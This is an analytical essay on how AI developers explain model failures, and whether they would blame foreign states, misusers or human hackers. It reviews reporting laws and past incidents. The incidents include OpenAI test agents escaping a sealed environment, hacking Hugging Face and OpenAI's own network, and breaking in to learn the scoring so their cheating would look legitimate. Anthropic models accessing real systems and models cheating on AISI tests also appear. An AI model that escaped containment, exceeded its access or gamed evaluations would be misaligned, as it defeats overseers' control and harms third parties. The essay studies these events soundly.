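In the theft story, a foreign state stole the model by copying its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, or tampered with it, perhaps by altering them. In the misuse story, the state's hackers posed as customers or tricked the agent by hiding instructions on a web page it read. In the human-hacker story, the state's hackers broke into the port themselves and the agent was not involved.

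| Story | What it hides | What it admits | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | The developer's own training produced the behaviour | Weak security | An untouched copy of the model does the same thing |
| Misuse | The agent chose to break in | Weak safeguards | The record of the instructions the agent received |
| Human hackers | The agent was involved at all | Nothing about the model | The port's logs, or the developer's record of what the agent did |

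Blaming human hackers would protect the developer best if people believed it, but the port has its own logs, which might lead investigators back to the developer's machines. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used its own monitoring to detect the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models. The story would be much safer for the developer if the agent had damaged only the developer's own systems.

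A developer's claim that a hostile state tampered with its AI agent is hard to test, because AI models do not respond the same way every time. Investigators could give an untouched copy of the model the same task and see whether it breaks in again. But if the untouched copy breaks in once in every 1,000 attempts on average, there is about a 61% chance that 500 repeats will produce no break-in (0.999⁵⁰⁰). The developer could then cite those clean runs as evidence of tampering. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 repeats.

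A developer can also compute a short code from the weights. Altering even one weight changes the code, so if it still matches the one recorded after training, nobody has altered the weights since. But a match doesn't rule out theft, because copying the weights doesn't change them. It also doesn't rule out that a spy corrupted the training data earlier.

The claim that a hostile state misused the agent depends on what the agent read. If the record contains only the shipping company's question and some harmless web pages, nobody tricked the agent. Checking this is usually simple, but the developer may be the only one who can do it.

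### Whom people blame when an AI robs a bank

When a malicious user is involved, people blame an AI much less, but they may not blame its developer much less. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) recruited British and American participants online for five studies. Participants read that an AI had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, then rated everyone involved from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how much blame each deserved.

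In the second study, just over 50 people read each of three versions. In the first, a user called Henry Brown told the AI to make money quickly by infiltrating accounts at the bank. In the second, he told it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose to hack the bank. In the third, Brown mentioned his political ambitions, and the AI decided on its own to seek money to gain influence.

The fourth study added the developer, with about 80 people reading each version. Where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had released the AI to beat its competitors even though its own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks. Where the AI chose to hack, the developer had not tested it properly, and Brown had gone shopping while the AI worked.

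| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | Not included |
| AI chooses the means | 49.7 | 73.7 | Not included |
| AI chooses the goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 | Not included |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored a warning | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| AI chooses the means, developer skipped tests | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

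The developer's blame was only about four points lower when Brown ordered the crime, and the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that a careless developer would gain little from the misuse story, much as the Acme Insurance Company gained little from the attacker's motive. But the developer's conduct differed between the two versions. People may think it worse to ignore a known danger than to fail to look for one, which could have offset some of the benefit of having a villain. The developer was also careless in both versions, so the study does not show how much a villain would help a careful one.

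Blaming the customer did not seem to work either. In the version where the AI chose the hacking, the developer said that users were supposed to watch the AI continuously. Participants blamed Brown, the customer, less than when the story left the developer out (36.4 versus 49.7), and their blame of the AI did not change significantly.

Another of the studies swapped the roles, so that the AI asked Brown to make money and Brown chose to hack the bank. He received an average blame score of 93.9, about 20 points more than the AI received for the same choice. People may therefore find it more satisfying to blame a human hacker than a machine, which would favour the human-hacker story.

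A developer might also reduce its share of the blame by stressing that the AI acted alone, without mentioning a foreign state. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, which concerned a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. They divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

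At first, 36% of the participants put some fault on the AI in at least one case. When they had to reassign that fault, they gave some of it to the victim or the user, instead of all of it to the company, in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%). Some of these participants scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 27% of the judgements the company got less than its proportional share. One participant had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. In the second round, this participant lowered the company's share to 30%, even though the AI's 15% had to go to someone else.

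The effect on the whole group was modest, because those 27% amount to only 26 of the 389 judgements analysed, or about 7%. In a final stage, the researchers explained how the percentages would affect the damages, but few participants changed their answers enough to cross a legal threshold. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that employers generally cannot escape liability by citing an employee's independence, and that the law could treat an AI the same way.

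Neither study included a foreign state. Henry Brown was a private individual, and the mock jurors judged unintentional harm. A foreign intelligence service might draw blame away from the developer because it seems harder to resist than Brown. But people might blame the developer more if they think anyone who builds such a powerful model should expect spies to want it.

### What the reporting laws ask

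Governments have begun to require reports of serious AI incidents. The deadlines and penalties do not depend on whether a foreign state was involved, but a developer's explanation of an incident can affect whether the developer has to report it.

| Law or bill | Status | Deadline for a report | Penalties and powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
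| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act binding, code voluntary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Officials can demand information or recall a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed in Congress | 15 days | Shutdown orders, and fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying them |

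The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers "frontier" models, which developers train with enormous computing power. It requires a report in four situations:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and the risk of a catastrophe rises materially.
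- A catastrophe occurs, meaning that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. It must have done so by helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, by escaping control, or by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

The phrase about human supervision could give a developer a reason to claim that a hostile state misused its model. Suppose an agent carries out a cyberattack that costs $2 billion but injures nobody. If the agent acted alone, the developer must report the attack. If Russian officers directed every step, the developer could argue that the attack had human supervision and need not be reported. If human hackers carried out the attack without a model, the developer would also have nothing to report. A state's theft of the model's weights is not reportable by itself unless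 somebody gets hurt.

Many model failures, however, give a developer no legal reason to lie. The break-in at the port would probably fall outside SB 53 whatever explanation the developer gave, as long as it injured nobody, cost less than $1 billion and did not involve deceiving the developer.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A false story about a foreign state could break this rule, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a weak deterrent. The rule applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a violation would cost even the smallest of them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Outsiders would also struggle to catch the lie by comparing the developer's report with its press release, because the public cannot obtain the reports through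 records requests, and even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines incidents in the same way but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. That period begins once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a report only after one has definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A developer in New York may therefore have to report before it knows who was responsible.

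The act also states that nothing in it prevents a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. According to the lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, this lets developers distinguish what they controlled from what third parties did. An honest developer needs that freedom when a state really has misused its model. New York has the same ban on misleading statements as California, so the clause does not permit lying, but it does make a foreign culprit an expected part of the report.

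The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act sets deadlines by type of harm. Developers have two days if they reasonably suspect that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These deadlines are the same whether the model acted alone or a state misused it.

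Reports under the code also need much more detail than those under the American laws. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report. Simply blaming "nation-state actors" would not be enough. If a developer does not yet know something, it must record that the information is missing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, so it can acknowledge that it does not know the culprit instead of guessing in the first week. But the code's criteria for reporting are unclear, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, so a developer could still argue that an incident was not serious enough to report.

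Blaming a state could make the most difference under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which two members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced in July 2026. The bill would let the homeland security secretary order a developer to shut down a model after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding from monitors or pursuing a goal that its "developer or operator" did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage.

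If the developer said that a foreign state had stolen a copy of the model, it could argue that no covered incident had occurred, because the state was the copy's operator and got what it intended. Blaming a spy who misused the model would probably work less well, because the bill mentions users separately from operators, and a spy with an ordinary account looks like a user. If the developer blamed human hackers, it would again have nothing to report.

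The bill offers an easier excuse than any of these because it exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. A developer whose model escaped during a test could cite the exemption without blaming anybody. But the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and a model loose on the internet is hardly in one.

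### Why AI developers may be more tempted

An AI developer may have to stop selling its main product after a breach, whereas an insurer can usually keep selling insurance. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to models or recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new models from Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Those controls are relevant here mainly because they show that a government can block access to models quickly.

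The threat of a halt increases what a developer could lose by being honest. In the simple model of the manager's decision, if the threat raised the cost of an honest account from 100 to 150, the company with no insurance at stake would gain from a false story whenever the chance of exposure was below about 83%, instead of 37%. This assumes that the false story prevents the halt and that exposure would not bring one later. Both assumptions are doubtful. A government that believes China has stolen a model may forbid the developer to train a stronger one until the developer improves its security.

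Rivalry with China gives American developers another motive to blame foreign hackers. Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would let China overtake the United States. A model failure weakens their case by suggesting that developers need more supervision, but blaming Chinese hackers could make the same incident look like a reason to develop AI faster.

However, the theft story is a poor argument against regulation. If China can steal whatever American developers build, building it faster helps China too, and Congress might decide to regulate the developers' security. The misuse story could similarly lead to rules about who may use the models.

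Developers also control more of the evidence than most hacked companies do. A developer may have the only full record of the agent's instructions and actions, and if it has not released the model, nobody else can repeat the task. SB 53 has no specific rule about preserving these records after an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer to keep the weights and telemetry (the automatic record of what a system did), but only after the secretary had issued an order.

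### Employees, evaluators and the value of owning up

A developer cannot easily keep its staff from learning what happened. Suppose that 50 employees know the agent broke into the port, and that each independently has a 2% chance of telling an outsider. There is then about a 64% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). After the Hugging Face intrusion, an unnamed source told Bloomberg that a third model had taken part, besides the two OpenAI had named.

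SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report violations, which may include misleading statements about catastrophic risk, to California's attorney general or a federal authority. If the developer punishes an employee for reporting and the employee sues, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. These rules don't protect an employee who goes to a reporter. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

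Outside evaluators can make a false story less believable, even if they never see the incident's logs. In mid-2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that all five advanced models it had tested tried to cheat on its hacking tests, at rates of 8% to 14%, often by attacking a system other than the intended target. If evaluators have already seen a model do this, its developer will find it hard to claim that the model would break into a port only after a foreign spy had altered it. But evaluators often depend on the developer for access, and they may never have tested the version that failed. New York's legislators also dropped a requirement for third-party audits from the final act.

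Admitting that its model carried out an attack can help a developer sell its models, whereas a hacked insurer seldom gains business by admitting fault. Customers may reasonably conclude that an agent able to break into a well-defended company is good at other difficult work too. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* remarks that the incident "doubles as an advertisement" for OpenAI's models. A developer that blamed human hackers would lose this benefit, because the hackers would get credit for the break-in. If it claimed instead that a foreign state had stolen the model and used it in the attack, it would keep some of the benefit, since a state would presumably steal only a model worth having.

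This benefit depends on the harm being small. If the port's cranes had killed ten people, few customers would be impressed by the agent's skill, and the developer would have a much stronger reason to blame someone else.

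## What AI developers have said when their systems failed

AI developers have often blamed others for what their models did, usually pranksters, critics or careless staff rather than a foreign government.

### Chatbots and their tormentors

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist messages. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft did not blame any state. Users of the message board 4chan had encouraged each other to corrupt Tay, but some of the worst posts came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, and using it took no skill. Lee also admitted a "critical oversight" and took responsibility for it.

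In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and attached examples of the company's GPT-4 model reproducing long passages of articles almost word for word. OpenAI told the court in February 2024 that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products", and that getting these results had taken tens of thousands of attempts. By "hack" it meant writing prompts that exploited a bug and broke its terms of use. Nobody had entered its computers without permission, and the newspaper's lawyer replied that his client had simply used the product to look for evidence. The number of attempts may matter in court, because readers are unlikely to cancel their subscriptions if getting an article for free takes thousands of prompts. But the prompts could extract the articles only because the model had memorised them in training. In 2025 the judge let the main copyright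 claims proceed.

In 2025, xAI and Elon Musk, who controls it, explained three failures of Grok, the company's chatbot on the social network X, and none of the explanations involved a state. In May, Grok repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's standing instructions and got round the company's review process. It did not say who, but it implied that an insider was responsible and admitted that a safeguard was weak. In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler. Musk first said that it had been too eager to please users and too easy to manipulate, but days later the company apologised and traced the behaviour to an update of its own code. In November, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, and Musk said it had been "manipulated by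 adversarial prompting". That explanation is weak because many of the questions people had posted were ordinary comparisons.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek came closer. On 27 January 2025 it restricted new registrations, citing "large-scale malicious attacks". Its app had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, so a rush of new users could explain at least some of the trouble, as a rush of users did at the FCC. DeepSeek didn't name an attacker, but Chinese state media quoted researchers at the Chinese security firm QiAnXin, who said the attacking addresses they had recorded were in the United States.

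The evidence of an attack on DeepSeek is fairly good, and much better than the FCC's. QiAnXin's researchers traced some of the traffic to two botnets (networks of hijacked machines). But this evidence does not implicate the American government. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged a 22-year-old Oregon man with running one of the botnets, RapperBot, as a service for hire. The charge doesn't show who paid for the attack on DeepSeek. The same week as the attack, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anybody could open online without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. No one has shown that DeepSeek reported the attacks to distract people from the exposed database, and it announced them before Wiz published its finding.

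### Anthropic and the Chinese hackers, 2025

Anthropic did name a state, but in a case of misuse rather than model failure. In November 2025 it reported with "high confidence" that a group sponsored by the Chinese government had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, and that people stepped in only at a few decision points. The hackers had split the operation into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defences.

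Several security researchers were unconvinced. Anthropic had not published any addresses or malware samples that other defenders could have looked for in their own networks, and it gave little evidence that the group was Chinese, let alone sponsored by a government. The figure of 80–90% was also hard to interpret, because Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic also had to correct its statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands in total, often several per second. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people to get rival open models regulated out of existence.

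Most of these criticisms have reasonable replies. Anthropic's best evidence was probably the hackers' accounts and the instructions they typed, and publishing those could have exposed the victims or taught others the method. The company said it had notified the affected organisations and the authorities, who could check at least part of its account. It also volunteered that its safeguards had failed and that Claude had made things up, which a pure advertisement would have left out. But none of this lets outsiders confirm China's role. In the Congressional Research Service's ranking, Anthropic's claim belongs between a security firm's research and a victim's own account, because the company was investigating its own product.

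Even if Anthropic was right to blame China, the hackers got past its safeguards by lying about their job, and a criminal gang could have told the same lie. Anthropic disclosed this, but the news coverage was mostly about China. Blaming a state can therefore draw attention away from a failed safeguard, even when the claim is well founded and the developer has disclosed the failure.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

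In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. The table compares what OpenAI knew with what the public heard, using dates from the technical report OpenAI published that August and from statements made at the time.

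| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Nothing |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to the hacking test, which they allowed to continue | Nothing |
| 5 July | A second alert showed that agents had taken control of an internal service | Nothing |
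| 11–13 July | Nothing about the intrusion at Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | An unidentified AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | The same, from Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A third alert showed suspicious activity, with no apparent link to Hugging Face | Nothing new |
| 20 July | Its own agents were probably responsible | Hugging Face's chief executive still spoke of "the initiating humans" |
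| 21 July | Its own agents were responsible | OpenAI's admission |
| 26 August | Most of the sequence above | OpenAI's technical report, with the missed alerts |

On 5 July, OpenAI's staff took the compromised service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. The next day, they told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had used. But the managers in charge of the response did not know about the message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

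Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had run from start to finish. The company found more than 17,000 recorded actions but did not know which model had carried them out. It said the model could have been a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had defeated, or an open one that had none. Both possibilities imply that a hostile person was using the model. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not name a state.

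On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that OpenAI's agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of one of OpenAI's machines and the same storage account.

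Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the hack. An OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any. OpenAI's own report later confirmed the main point, that it had connected its agents to the break-in only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible, but it was less candid about how it had found out. Its statement that "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally" was true of the alert on 19 July. But a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught its agents while they were still active, when Hugging Face had stopped them six days before that alert. OpenAI also left out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, though this may have been innocent, since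 its investigators had only a day or so to connect the events. A week later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still listed the date of OpenAI's discovery among the open questions.

The admission also called the hack "unprecedented" and stressed its "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". This resembles a sophistication claim, except that the attacker was OpenAI's own product. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who objected to that emphasis. He argued that describing an AI as acting on its own shifts some of the blame away from the company, when people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought that the agent had carried out the hack "all by itself", as far as anyone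 could tell.

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the company's choices made the attack much more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later experiment in which running the models with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT's users get could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

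In the same blog post, published on 26 August, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report of the same date, it wrote only that they "could have". Only the first wording admits fault, a difference that could matter in a lawsuit. OpenAI published 37 pages even though it had retained the security firm CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, an arrangement that often lets a company keep investigators' findings secret.

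Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis that day that corrected part of OpenAI's account. In July OpenAI had said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood, which had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, found that the agents could already produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. This reflected worse on the models' training than a search for answers would have, because it meant that the agents had been covering up their cheating.

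However, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7–13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period excludes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and the discovery on 19 and 20 July, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew and when. Forlini also notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. Those instructions would help to settle how far Cools was right.

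### Why nobody blamed a foreign state

Hugging Face had a chance to blame a foreign state before OpenAI had one. The intruder had entered through weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, and for five days nobody could contradict the company about who was responsible. China would have been an easy country to name. The Stack notes that Hugging Face published its disclosure on the day a powerful new Chinese model, Kimi K3, shook the markets. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) thought that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been "an international crisis".

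Hugging Face had no evidence against China, and it had a commercial reason to be careful about blaming it. Its business depends on open models, many of them Chinese, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has campaigned against restricting them. Accusing China would have strengthened the case for restrictions. In its disclosure, the company instead pointed out that American models had refused to help analyse the attack and that a Chinese model had done the analysis.

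Before he knew who was behind the incident, David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, cited it as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). A day later, the attacker turned out to be an American model with some of its limits removed. That doesn't refute Sacks's point about defenders, but it shows how quickly people fit an unsolved attack into an existing argument about China.

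Delangue wrote after the admission that his company had suspected a frontier laboratory, a developer of the most advanced models, "given the sophistication of the agent" (Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*). People in the earlier cases tended to treat skill as a sign of a government, but here it pointed to a company because few organisations of any kind had models that could do this. Delangue was writing with hindsight, and his company's disclosure had not mentioned a laboratory as a possible source. But if he did suspect one, his investigators would have paid attention to a machine name that led to OpenAI.

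By the time OpenAI knew what had happened, it would have had difficulty telling a credible false story. Hugging Face had the machine name, the storage account and the stolen credentials, and the FBI had a complaint. Hugging Face's logs would have contradicted any claim that human hackers were responsible. OpenAI could have claimed that foreign spies had stolen the model, but Hugging Face had recovered some of the agent's records from a machine the agent had used outside OpenAI. These showed that the agent was working on OpenAI's hacking test, a task that a spy who had stolen the model would have had little reason to set. OpenAI staff who knowingly gave the FBI a false account would also have risked prosecution.

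Under the simple model of the manager's decision, a false story would not have benefited OpenAI, because exposure was close to certain. Its honesty about who was responsible is therefore what one would expect even from a purely selfish company. The speed of its announcement counts slightly in its favour. According to Reuters, its executives were preparing for a possible stock market listing, which gave them a reason to delay, but they announced the company's role a day after discovering it. However, Hugging Face also knew by then and could have announced it first.

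Some people suspected OpenAI of the opposite lie, that it had exaggerated the hack to advertise its models. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one online discussion of the incident. He replied that Hugging Face would have had to join the conspiracy. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies' first accounts gave materially different descriptions of how the agent had got in. A joint stunt would have produced more closely matched accounts. Later reports showed that each company had described part of a longer chain of events.

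### Failures that only the developer can see

The case is well documented mainly because of Hugging Face's records, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it had the only records. But the same agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, which no outsider would have noticed. By 19 July they had gained administrator access to part of the network, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI connected this internal breach to the one at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed its own.

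To its credit, OpenAI eventually disclosed the internal breach and the missed alerts. But it disclosed the 27 June alert 60 days later, when Hugging Face had already released a detailed timeline and reporters were asking what OpenAI had known. Before 16 July, it had told the maker of the compromised software about a flaw but had told the public nothing. Nobody can say whether it would have disclosed any of this if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

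A developer does not need to blame foreign hackers for a failure that nobody else can see, because it can stay silent. It would need someone to blame if outsiders could see the damage but not the cause, for example if an AI agent shut down a chatbot that millions of people use. DeepSeek was in roughly that position in January 2025. Its users knew they could not register, but only DeepSeek could see how much of the traffic was hostile. None of the 2026 cases shows what an American developer would say in that situation.

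Anthropic's disclosures are better evidence that a developer can be candid when it could have kept quiet. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests*, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three hadn't noticed. Anthropic could probably have hidden at least those two incidents without a cover story.

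Anthropic put part of the blame on a contractor, not a foreign state. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the testing environment, had left a live connection, and the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. This plausibly explains how the models reached real systems, but Anthropic was still responsible for checking the connection before it ran models without their usual safeguards, just as the Australian Bureau of Statistics was still responsible for checking the census site despite IBM's mistakes.

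The first announcement was also incomplete. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them. In August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR, it discovered a set that its search had missed. Anthropic disclosed in a later assessment that these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The incident had gone unreported for about seven months, apparently because nobody had looked at those transcripts, but an outsider who saw only the delay might have suspected a cover-up. Preparing records for an outside evaluator seems to have brought the incident to light, which is a good argument for giving evaluators access even to the records of developers that mean to be honest.

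Outside testers can also find incidents themselves. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the Institute's tests, so Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this incident from those in July because the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

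In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed that a model had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic had encouraged other developers to search their records, but outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer found nothing, found something and hid it, or never searched. The argument that silence should look suspicious is therefore weak here.

### What the admissions cost

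In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Delangue, who had thanked OpenAI for its help in July, asked it to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence as compensation and to release full details of the hack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold while it improved its security.

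The European Commission's AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews' report that the Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, with some arguing that its research exemption covers tests of this kind.

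By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. A company with sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation of California's law.

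Most of this results from OpenAI's failure rather than its decision to admit it, because Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI's agents anyway. But if Anthropic had not searched its old records and published what it found, the Commission might never have learned of the incidents that the victims had missed. A developer that has not yet searched its own records could reasonably conclude that not searching is safer.

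The Commission still has good reason to ask questions. A company that discloses an incident chooses what to include, as OpenAI did on 21 July, and if a regulator accepted every voluntary account, companies could easily avoid scrutiny by disclosing only part of what happened. But the Commission could treat a company that reported its own failure more leniently than one that hid it. If it fines both equally, other developers will have less reason to look for incidents that nobody else has noticed.
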